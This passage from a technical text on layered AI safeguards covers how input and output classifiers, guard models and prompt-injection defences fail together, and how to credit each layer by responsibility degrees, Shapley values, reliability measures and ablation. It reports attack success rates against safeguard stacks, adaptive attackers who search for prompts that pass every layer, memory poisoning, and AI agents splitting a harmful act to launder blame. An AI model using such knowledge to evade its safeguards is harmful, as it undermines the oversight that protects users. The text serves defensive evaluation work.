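An attacker can also try again with a different request. Suppose each request that gets past the input classifier has a 20% chance of getting past the output classifier, independently of the others. After five such requests, there is a 67% chance that at least one harmful answer has reached the user. If the output classifier caught the first four, readers of a report that described each as harmless because "the other layer caught it" would have had no warning that the fifth could get through.

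Sometimes the other layer flags the request without stopping it. The safeguards in Yang's study could return "review", which refers an action to a person. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A referral gives no protection if nobody is available to review the action, or if the action runs while the reviewer is still deciding.

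A layer may also catch requests that would not have produced a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe on one model blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of the blocked prompts would have produced a harmful answer without it. The pattern of successful attacks was nearly the same with the probe as with no safeguard. To show that a catch prevented a harmful answer, testers need to know what the model would have answered.

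### Three different questions about shared failure

Testers can easily overestimate how much two classifiers' weaknesses overlap if they compare the information obtained rather than the prompts that got through. Suppose they attack the input classifier alone and then the output classifier alone, and obtain the same forbidden information both times. If they used different prompts, each classifier might have caught the prompt that got past the other.

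Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that reports tend to confuse:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the extent to which attackers can obtain the same kinds of harmful content past each layer when they attack each layer separately and adapt to it.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is the extent to which two layers miss the same input. This is the quantity in the joint miss formula.
- *The assembled-stack residual* is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker faces all the layers working together.

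Behaviour-level vulnerability, prompt-level co-failure and the residual don't determine one another. If attackers can get every kind of harmful content past each classifier by writing prompts specifically for it, behaviour-level vulnerability is 100%. But if each classifier catches every prompt written for the other, prompt-level co-failure on those prompts is zero. Attackers might still find new prompts that get past both, so the residual could be anything from zero to 100%.

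Measuring how often layers fail together on a fixed set of prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker who faces the whole stack will search for different prompts. Layers can also affect each other. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the prompt, so a later layer may receive input that it didn't receive when testers ran it alone.

If a tester calculates a correlation from separate attacks on each layer and puts it into the joint miss formula, the result won't be the deployed pipeline's joint miss rate.

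### What the seven-safeguard study found

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on their stack of seven safeguards. The stack contained two filters on the prompt's text, two probes, and a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. It also included an extra instruction that encourages refusal and a method that compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of a prompt. They used 100 harmful requests from a benchmark. The main target was the open model Vicuna-7B, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7B. Both models are from 2023.

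For the first quantity, the team attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which behaviours it failed to stop. Some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, so two safeguards can fail on the same ones without sharing a weakness. To measure this effect, the team ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguards. The average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards' failures has to exceed that baseline before there is evidence that the pairing itself matters.

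None of the 21 possible pairs exceeded the baseline by a measurable amount. Five were above it by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. When the team accounted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation in those pairs fell by 71%, so the unadjusted figures alone could make the safeguards' weaknesses seem to overlap more than they do.

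The safeguards' failures were strongly associated, but the experiment could not attribute the association to the safeguards. The source may not matter much to an operator if two layers both fail on the easy behaviours. It does matter when choosing a replacement, because a safeguard that works differently won't help if the shared failures come from the model. Yang had similar trouble with the judges of agent actions. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of their excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation.

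For the second quantity, the team ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, but one text filter and one probe blocked none. That filter and probe had a correlation of 1.000, because with either one the user would have received the unprotected model's own answer every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such tests, since otherwise a correlation this high could mean either that two layers share a blind spot or that neither does anything.

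The guard model also provided most of the protection against the separate attacks. With no safeguard, the first attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. But a second kind of attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, despite using about a thirtieth of the search effort.

The second attack succeeded in only 0.22 of attempts even against the unprotected model, so the guard model reduced its success by only about an eighth, compared with about 96% for the first attack. These comparisons come from separate searches, so they don't give the exact chance that the guard model would miss a particular prompt, but they show how much the severity of a near miss can depend on the attacker. A report that relied on the first attack would treat a miss by a layer in front of this guard model as minor, even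 though the same miss would be serious under the second attack.

For the third quantity, the team attacked the assembled stack. With all seven safeguards in place, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, too few to compare with a prediction. The team therefore removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards together. The team predicted the result from the separate tests by counting the behaviours on which all six had failed.

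| Share of attempts that succeeded | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from separate tests of the six safeguards | 0.473 | 0.013 |
| Measured against the six together | 0.573 | 0.063 |
| Measured against the best of the six alone | 0.647 | 0.053 |

On both models, the combined safeguards were weaker than the separate tests suggested. On Vicuna-7B, the six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. On Llama-2-7B, there was no improvement. The team also attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna-7B, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

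Separate tests also underestimated the harm to ordinary users. At least one of the seven safeguards, tested on its own, rejected 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had rejected on its own.

These results come only from small, old models, one set of behaviours, two kinds of attack and single-request conversations. The researchers ran the test on shared prompts only once. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded, and its verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it judged the same response twice. Replacing some of its labels with a human's left the main conclusion about the 21 pairs unchanged, but the human was one of the researchers.

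The method also works best on weak safeguards, because a layer that almost never fails leaves too few failures to correlate. Llama-2-7B refused so many requests that the three estimates behind its baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which made the comparison between pairs useless. The numbers shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems, which may have much stronger classifiers. The distinction between the three quantities still applies to any stack, because it follows from what each test holds fixed.

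### Evidence that a redundant layer would have caught it

Developers often want to call a miss unimportant because another layer "would have caught it". This may happen when a red team has tested one layer with the others switched off, or when an outage kept the second layer from running. The claim is a counterfactual about a particular input, so the first step is to test the other layer on that input.

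As with a disabled classifier, the tester should run the saved text through the second layer as configured in the deployed service. If earlier layers change the text, the second layer has to receive the changed text. A low miss rate on a standard benchmark can't replace this test, because the benchmark probably contains few inputs that the first layer misses.

If the second layer blocks the input, the developer can say that it would have caught that input. To show how serious such misses are in general, the tester has to run the second layer on all the inputs that the first layer missed and report how many there were and how many the second layer blocked. From "The output classifier blocked 80 of the 100 answers that followed an input miss," a reader can see the margin and get some idea of its uncertainty. The report should give separate counts for each kind of attack, since an average could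 hide a difference as large as the one between the guard model's two results.

Even complete results on saved inputs cover only attacks that somebody has already written. A claim that the service will withstand an attacker requires a separate test in which the red team attacks the whole stack with every layer running and can adapt to all of them. Without that test, the stack of six safeguards on Vicuna-7B would have looked ten percentage points safer than it was.

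## Dividing credit among layers in numbers

To decide which classifier to keep or improve, an operator needs a number for how much a block mattered, not just the knowledge that it was a cause of safety. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Computer scientists, game theorists and reliability engineers have proposed ways to calculate a layer's worth. In the example pipeline, their methods credit the input classifier with between 18% and 90% of harmful requests because they measure different things.

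### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no Halpern-Pearl definition into a scale from 0 to 1. An event that is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has the degree

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on the event.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the six remaining supporters could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has degree 1.

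When two classifiers block the same answer in parallel, each has degree 1/2, because its block makes a difference only after one changes the other classifier's verdict. In a sequential pipeline, the input classifier has degree 1. Its block makes a difference once one holds B₂ at its actual value of 0, meaning that the output classifier blocks nothing, and holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change.

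| What happened | Input classifier | Output classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block, in parallel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both would block, in sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input classifier misses, output classifier blocks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both miss (responsibility for the harm) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one; in the 6–5 election, they add up to six. Halpern notes that they don't behave like probabilities, so a report that prints them as percentages will confuse its readers.

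Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If three parallel layers all block a request, each has degree 1/3, and any two of them could have failed without harm. A degree of 1 would normally indicate that safety depended on a single component. That would be wrong for the sequential pipeline, because the second classifier was a backup for the first.

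They saw the same difficulty in the story of the two children throwing rocks, where Suzy gets degree 1 only if one may suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses. If one rules that out as unreasonable, her degree falls to 1/2. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version fitted to Halpern's modified definition, which divides 1 by the total number of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. The sequential pipeline has one of each, so this version also gives 1/2.

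In *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same modified definition. The definition never changes another variable from its actual value, so they consider 1/(k + 1) inapplicable and report the number of held variables separately. For a red-team report, 1/2 seems more useful for a first blocker with a working backup. Testers who publish such degrees should say how they counted, because the counting method can double the number.

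The formula also depends only on the size of the smallest change that would make an event decisive, not on how many changes would do so. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out that a part of a system with one route to being decisive, involving three elements, gets more responsibility than a part with hundreds of routes involving four. Halpern calls the definition naive and sketches alternatives, including letting responsibility fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, and using the share of possible changes that would make the event decisive. To illustrate the second alternative, suppose one voter controls eight votes, which can be split, another controls three, and both support the winner. The second voter becomes decisive under three of the eight ways in which the first could have voted differently, so their degree of responsibility would be 3/8 instead of 1/2.

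Experiments that Halpern cites suggest that people judge responsibility by something like the original formula, but also consider how many ways an event could have mattered. A more recent study, cited by Sardianos and colleagues, found that no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, instead grade causes by how normal the imagined alternatives are. On their approach, an unusual crash could be more of a cause than a routine miss, even if both have degree 1.

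### When the other layer's verdict is unknown

An assessor needs to know all the facts to calculate a degree of responsibility. When some facts are unknown, Chockler and Halpern average the degree over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

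Suppose the input classifier in a parallel pipeline blocked an answer, and the log has lost the output classifier's verdict. If there is a 0.8 chance that the output classifier would have blocked too, the input classifier's expected responsibility for the safe outcome is

0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

"Expected responsibility" is a better name here, since nobody is to blame for a good outcome. It is 0.8 if the two classifiers miss independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the output classifier would have blocked 87% of what the input classifier blocked, and expected responsibility drops to 0.57. A tester who runs the output classifier on the saved answer can replace this average with 1/2 if the classifier blocks the answer, or 1 if it doesn't.

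The result also depends on whether it is calculated before or after the harm occurs. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so the expected cost rises to $100.

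An engineer who switches off the output classifier is in a similar position. When a harmful request arrives, the input classifier has a 10% chance of missing it, and harm follows if it does. In 80% of those cases a working output classifier would have blocked the answer, so the engineer's decision has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the other 20% the output classifier would also have missed, and the degree is 1/2. The engineer's degree of blame is therefore 0.09 for each harmful request before the outcome is known, and 0.9 once harm has occurred.

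An engineer who believed that the input classifier never misses would calculate a degree of blame of 0 beforehand. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Given the doctor's beliefs, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known, and the definition also works with the beliefs the doctor should have had. If someone has measured a pipeline's miss rates, it seems fair to use them, whether or not the engineer looked them up.

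### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility describe single requests. To divide the credit for a pipeline's whole record, many researchers use the Shapley value, which *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) traces to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups that work together might divide what they gain. The theory describes a game by a function v that gives the worth of every possible set of players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

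For a pipeline, the players are the layers. The worth of a set of layers can be its block rate, the share of harmful requests those layers would block if no others were running. Suppose the input classifier misses 0.1 of harmful requests, the output classifier misses 0.2, and their misses are independent. Then the empty set has a worth of 0, the input classifier alone 0.90, the output classifier alone 0.80, and the two together 0.98.

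Now imagine adding the layers one at a time in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is the average amount by which the block rate rises when that layer is added. For n layers, layer i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other layers, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the layers in S come before i. With two layers it is always 1/2, so:

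- Input classifier: ½ × (0.90 − 0) + ½ × (0.98 − 0.80) = 0.54
- Output classifier: ½ × (0.80 − 0) + ½ × (0.98 − 0.90) = 0.44

Game theorists defend this rule by showing that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
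- Additivity: if one adds two games together, such as blocks of biology requests and blocks of cybersecurity requests, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the two games.

Additivity makes the result easier to understand because one can divide the credit for each request separately. If several layers would block a request, they split the credit for it equally. Of 1,000 harmful requests, both classifiers would block 720, so each gets credit for 360. The input classifier also gets credit for the 180 that only it would block, for a total of 540. The output classifier gets credit for the 80 that only it would block, for a total of 440.

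In a parallel pipeline, 1/(k + 1) also gives an equal split among the layers that would block, since m layers that all block have degree 1/m each. So when any one block is enough, a layer's Shapley value is its average degree of responsibility for safety in the parallel pipeline. This agrees with the earlier 0.6, since 540 divided by the 900 requests that the input classifier blocks is also 0.6.

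### Three rules for the same pipeline

There are two simpler alternatives to the Shapley value. One credits each blocked request to the first layer that blocks it, as in the service's log. The other credits a layer with how much the block rate would fall if the operator removed that layer. The table shows all three methods applied to the example pipeline. The second pair of columns uses a correlation of 0.5, for which the joint miss formula gives a block rate of 0.92.

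| Rule | Input, independent misses | Output, independent misses | Input, correlation 0.5 | Output, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to block | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Loss on removal | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Crediting whichever layer blocks a request first reflects what happened, and it agrees with the verdict on preemption that the layer that acted was the actual cause. But it makes a layer's score depend heavily on its position. Suppose the operator lets the model answer every request, runs the output classifier first, and runs the input classifier only on what gets through. The pipeline still blocks 98% of harmful requests, and neither classifier has changed, but the output classifier's credit rises from 0.08 to 0.80 and the input classifier's falls from 0.90 to 0.18. At a correlation of 0.5, the reversed order gives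 the output classifier 0.80 and the input classifier 0.12.

Loss on removal is the drop in the block rate when one layer is removed. The losses don't add up to the block rate, because neither layer gets credit for the requests that both would block. With independent misses, the losses total 0.26, while the block rate is 0.98. For an operator who wants to save the cost of running the output classifier, its loss on removal, 0.08, is the right figure, and neither of the others would help.

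The Shapley value divides credit fairly, if fairness means that a layer's position should not matter. With two layers, it is the average of a layer's first-to-block scores in the two possible orders, so the input classifier gets 0.54, halfway between 0.90 and 0.18. This could be useful for dividing a budget or a bonus between two teams, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one layer stopped working.

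The right-hand columns show that the choice of rule can hide how little protection a classifier adds. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, the loss from removing the output classifier falls by three quarters, but its Shapley value falls only from 0.44 to 0.41. At the highest possible correlation, the output classifier adds no protection, but its Shapley value is still 0.40.

Real layers don't always combine as neatly as these two. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system. Reversing such a stack could change how much it blocks and which layer gets the credit. Adding layers can also help attackers. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents operating simulated control rooms, reports that switching on a full set of guardrails cut the attackers' success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini. On Claude Haiku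 4.5, with the other settings unchanged, the guardrails raised it by 9.8 points. A possible reason is that the guardrails reacted to structured actions, and Claude's harmful turns were more often plain prose. A layer's credit can therefore be negative, whether it is measured by removing the layer or by the Shapley value, and a figure measured with one model may have the wrong sign for another.

### Credit for combinations nobody deploys

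The output classifier's Shapley value of 0.44 depends on its block rate of 0.80 when run alone. If the operator would never run it alone, that rate may not belong in the calculation. Seven layers have 128 possible sets, and nearly all of them would be products that don't exist.

One reply is that layers do sometimes work alone. During an outage of the input classifier, only the output classifier is running, and the 0.80 then measures the protection users have. The other reply is that fairness sometimes requires considering arrangements that nobody plans to use. If the input classifier gets most of the credit only because it runs first, the output team can complain that the split reflects engineering convenience.

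Both replies are weaker for a layer that can't function by itself. In the earlier routed pair, a screen forwards 90% of harmful requests to a second stage that blocks 80% of what it receives, so together they block 72%. If nothing reaches the second stage without the screen, each stage blocks nothing alone and gets a Shapley value of 0.36, while removing either one loses 0.72. But if removing the screen means sending everything to the second stage, the block rate rises to 0.80, and the screen's contribution to blocking is negative. The definition of removal can matter just as much in practice. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that switching off one routed stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "switching off" meant.

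If the layers leave the text unchanged, testers can run each one on the same fixed prompts and use the recorded verdicts to calculate the worth of all 128 sets of layers. They can't do this for attackers who adapt to each set, so the resulting Shapley value divides only the credit for blocking the fixed prompts.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) raises a further objection with a short proof. If two identical models are worth 1 together and each is worth 1 alone, either could be removed without loss. The Shapley value still gives each of them 1/2, so it can't detect the redundancy. The proof is correct, and it is a good reason not to use the Shapley value to choose which layers to cut. It is a weaker objection to using the Shapley value to divide credit, because identical layers should get equal credit, and giving both of them none would leave the blocks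 unexplained.

The uniqueness proof doesn't settle which measure is right either. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), on measuring each database entry's responsibility for a query's answer, argues that the axioms don't rule out other reasonable measures. For instance, someone measuring the effect of removal will reject the efficiency axiom, because the losses from separate removals need not add up to the total.

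### Why a good redundant layer can score zero

Loss on removal has the opposite weakness. Two perfect classifiers would each score zero, because removing either one would let nothing more through, even though removing both would let everything through. The better a layer's backup is, the less the layer seems to contribute, so every layer in a well-built pipeline can look useless.

Sardianos and colleagues are concerned with a malicious version of this effect, which they call "attribution laundering". Several AI agents divide up a harmful act so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. An investigator who applies the but-for test to each agent then finds nobody responsible. To expose this, they compare the harm that removing all the agents would avert with the sum of what removing each one would avert:

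synergy residual = (effect of removing all − sum of effects of removing each) / effect of removing all

A value near 1 means no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. A value at or below 0 means individual agents could have prevented it on their own.

The same formula works for protection. In the example pipeline, removing both classifiers loses 0.98 and the separate removals lose 0.26 in total, so the residual is 0.73. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.85. An operator who saw only the two small losses might conclude that the classifiers do little, but the residual would show otherwise. Sardianos and colleagues report Shapley values alongside the residual, so that readers see how credit is divided and are warned that much of it belongs to no single agent. Their design is still only a proposal, and nobody has calibrated the residual. They also accept that redundancy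 added for reliability produces the same pattern as laundering, so a high residual in a safety pipeline is no cause for suspicion.

Loss on removal doesn't need this correction when the operator is deciding whether to remove a single layer. A loss near zero correctly indicates that removing that layer would change little. But it is dangerous to remove two layers at once because each has a loss near zero. The operator should recalculate after each removal, because the surviving layer's score will have risen. With two perfect classifiers, it rises from 0 to 1.

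Real layers do not always score near zero. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), an analysis of attacks on language models behind three defences, reports that each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed. This held for every model and set-up tested, so removing any of the three would have reduced protection.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers have been ranking the parts of redundant systems since the 1960s. Their "importance measures" treat the system as something that fails, which for the pipeline means that both classifiers miss. With independent misses this happens to 2% of harmful requests. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, review the standard measures:

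- *Birnbaum importance* is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails.
- *Risk achievement worth* is how much riskier the system becomes if the component is certain to fail.
- *Risk reduction worth* is how much safer it becomes if the component never fails.
- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the probability that the component has failed, given that the system has.
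- *Barlow–Proschan importance* is the probability that the component's failure is the one that brings the system down.

Engineers express the second and third as either ratios or differences. The first four, expressed as differences, have the following values for the example pipeline.

| Measure | Input classifier | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Risk achievement worth | 0.18 | 0.08 |
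| Risk reduction worth | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 1 | 1 |

Risk achievement worth is the same measure as the loss on removal. Risk reduction worth shows that making either classifier perfect would eliminate all the harm, which none of the three rules showed. The two are therefore equally good candidates for improvement, even though removing the input classifier would increase harm more. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) drew this distinction between a nuclear plant feature's importance in maintaining the present level of risk and its importance in reducing risk further.

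The Fussell–Vesely figures are both 1 because harm requires both layers to miss, but the measure is more informative in larger systems. Borgonovo and Smith's example has two redundant lines, each with a pump and a valve that must both work, much as the output classifier needed both correct routing and the right file. Losing any of the four parts disables its line, so all four have the same risk achievement worth, 8.84 times the normal risk. Fussell–Vesely importance is 0.61 for each pump and 0.41 for each valve, because the pumps fail more often and are involved in more of the system's failures.

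In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show how these measures are related. Birnbaum importance is the sum of the probability that repairing the component would restore a failed system and the probability that breaking it would make a working system fail. For the input classifier, these are 0.02 and 0.18. They observe that the first probability interests someone defending a system, and the second someone planning to sabotage it.

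They also prove that two ways of calculating Birnbaum importance are guaranteed to agree only if failures are independent. One changes a component's state, and the other compares cases in which it happened to fail with cases in which it didn't. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. Changing the input classifier's verdict changes the outcome whenever the output classifier would miss the request, which is still 20% of harmful requests, so the first method gives an importance of 0.2. Harm follows 80% of the requests that the input classifier misses and none that it blocks, so the second method gives 0.8. That figure also reflects the difficulty of the requests. Borgonovo and Smith use such comparisons to save computing time in simulations with independent failures, and leave failures with a common cause to future work. A tester who used the second method on these correlated classifiers would overstate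 the input classifier's importance by a factor of four.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show that the Barlow–Proschan measure equals the Shapley value from game theory when components are equally likely to fail in any order and nobody repairs them. The two differ when components are repaired. One of their examples is a system that fails when component 3 is down together with component 1 or component 2. The example pipeline has this structure if component 3 is the input classifier and the other two are the output classifier's routing and its model file. Without repairs, the input classifier's failure is the one that brings down the pipeline two thirds of the time, and each of the others is a sixth of the time. If engineers fix all faults quickly, the input classifier's share falls to a half and the others rise to a quarter each. Operators do repair classifiers, so the Shapley value may not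 measure how often each fault will be the one that makes the pipeline fail.

Nuclear regulators rely on more than one number. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that different measures give different insights, and that an expert panel makes the final decision about which equipment needs special treatment.

### Sharing out harm among AI systems

Researchers have recently started using Shapley values to divide responsibility for what AI systems do. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions of many agents, measured against a safe baseline. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to score each attack by how much its examples help developers build defences.

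Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a case that closely resembles two failed layers. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Either could have prevented the crash by stopping, but on the ice the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The worth of a set of cars is the chance of a crash if those cars act as they did and the others do their best to avoid one. The worth is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone, and 0.12 for neither. The Shapley values are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The first car bears more responsibility for not trying to stop because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 0.12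 chance of a crash even if both cars had tried to stop.

Suppose both classifiers in the example pipeline are switched off and a harmful answer gets out. The chance of harm is 1 with both off, 0.2 with only the input classifier off, 0.1 with only the output classifier off, and 0.02 with both on. By the same method, the input classifier's outage gets 0.54 of the responsibility and the output classifier's gets 0.44, matching their shares of the credit for blocking.

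It is doubtful that harm should be divided like this. If both classifiers would have blocked the answer, each outage has a degree of responsibility of 1, because restoring either classifier would have prevented the harm. Under the Shapley value, each outage's share instead shrinks as more layers fail. If ten equally good layers were all off, each outage would get about a tenth, although any one of the ten teams could have prevented the harm alone. Chockler and Halpern cite a conflicting principle of American injury law, that a defendant's responsibility doesn't decrease because someone else's wrongdoing also caused the injury.

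*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several methods of dividing blame and concludes that none is best, because the properties people want from them conflict. For a pipeline, this conflict is easier to manage if credit and blame follow different rules. Dividing credit among the layers makes sense for blocked requests, because the layers made some of one another's blocks unnecessary. When any of several layers could have stopped a harmful answer, each team should see a full blame score of 1 next to its own layer.

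## Measuring what a layer contributes by experiment

Every rule for dividing credit among layers depends on what the pipeline would have done if one layer had been different. Arithmetic is enough to work this out for the example pipeline, but testers have to run an experiment on a real one. The usual experiment, which machine-learning researchers call ablation, is to switch a layer off, send the same prompts again and count how many more attacks get through.

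Developers measured 16 of the 19 defences in the survey by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş either by ablation or by running each layer separately. All 19 guard against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read, such as a document or an error message. Ablation is popular because a switch that turns a layer off is easy to build and the result is one number per layer.

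*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Saleem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a thorough example. The team protected a customer-support chatbot with three layers: one that screens the user's input, one that labels each piece of text by source and restricts which instructions the model may follow, and one that checks the output. They tested all seven combinations on three language models. On average, 71.4% of attacks succeeded with no layers and 11.3% with all three.

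| Layer | Drop in successful attacks when it runs alone | Rise when it alone is removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Input screen | 27.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Source labels | 19.6 points | 15.4 points |
| Output check | 32.8 points | 20.2 points |

The input screen did more than the source labels when each ran alone, but the full set missed it less. The three separate drops add up to 79.6 points, while the layers together achieved only 60.1, as one would expect if they catch some of the same attacks. (The paper's conclusion states the opposite, that the combined effect exceeds the sum.)

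Something besides the choice of layers may also have changed between runs. The input screen alone blocked 5.1% of harmless queries, but the three layers together blocked only 4.8%. The screen runs first, so it should block the same queries whatever comes after it. Saleem and colleagues say the rate fell because the source labels let fewer injections reach the output check, but harmless queries contain no injections.

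In a sequential pipeline, a layer can also show no effect because earlier layers left it nothing to do. *MutMem* (2026) tests protections for an AI agent's stored memory, into which an attacker has planted false entries. Without protection, the agent retrieved planted text for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer removed all of it. Adding a second layer changed nothing in 200 pairs of runs, and a third, which withholds suspicious entries, had none left to withhold. *MutMem* therefore gives no estimate of how well the third layer works, though a tester who saw only that switching it off made no difference might conclude that it was useless.

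### What "off" does with a stage's traffic

In a routed pipeline, switching off a stage leaves the inputs it would have judged without a verdict. The software can allow them, leave them blocked, or send them down a fallback path that engineers wrote for outages. The stage's score can vary greatly depending on which option is used.

If testers switched off the heavier classifier in the two-stage cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, its apparent contribution would depend on how the service handled the requests the light classifier forwards. If the service lets those requests through, neither classifier blocks anything, and the heavier one seems to provide all the protection. If the service refuses them all, it stops at least as many attacks as before, and the heavier classifier seems to provide no protection. In that case, the heavier classifier's contribution is to let harmless users still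 get answers when the light classifier forwards their requests.

Only one of the 19 defences came with a full account of how traffic was handled after a layer was deleted. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches AI agents at Uber. A quick triage step closes events that look clearly harmless and forwards the rest to a slower reasoning step. To test triage, the team removed it and sent every event to the reasoning step. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, false alarms from none to two, and the cost per task by 29%.

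Triage therefore reduced detection, as the screen did in the earlier routed example when removing it meant forwarding everything. Triage is meant to save money and avoid false alarms, and it helped with both. If turning triage off had meant forwarding nothing, the system would have detected no attacks, and triage would have looked indispensable.

The survey also found that none of the 19 reports gave figures for how much of the traffic reaching a later stage consisted of attacks, although that share limits what the stage can do. Five teams tried a different model in a stage, but no team kept a stage running while holding its verdict constant.

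### Four operations on one gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried these tests on BARBICAN, a gateway their research group had built to check text passing between an AI model and outside tools. The gateway uses text patterns and a comparison with known attacks to decide clear cases, and sends borderline inputs to a small neural classifier called the arbitrator. It blocks any input the arbitrator judges malicious and releases one judged benign only if a further rule permits it, so the arbitrator can't clear a threat by itself. Unresolved inputs stay blocked.

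The team ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway, half of them malicious. With no changes, it repeated every decision from an earlier recorded evaluation, in which it had been right 88.26% of the time. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts. The team then compared four operations that researchers often report under the single name of ablation:

- *Deletion* switches the stage off.
- *Substitution* keeps the stage running but replaces its verdict with the same fixed one every time.
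- *Repair* corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else.
- *Transplant* puts a different classifier in the stage's place.

| Test of the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its inputs allowed | 674 |
| Off, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, with its inputs sent down the fallback path | 12 |
| Verdict fixed to "benign" | 140 |
| Verdict fixed to "malicious" | 12 |

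An ordinary ablation would have reported 674 changes, because the gateway's own switch allows the arbitrator's inputs. All but one of those changes were attacks that now got through. Besides turning off the classifier, the switch took the 7,453 prompts out of review, so the rule that blocks unresolved inputs no longer applied to them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them anyway, and the other 686 got through, compared with 12 in normal operation. Most of the 674 changes therefore came from losing the blocking rule.

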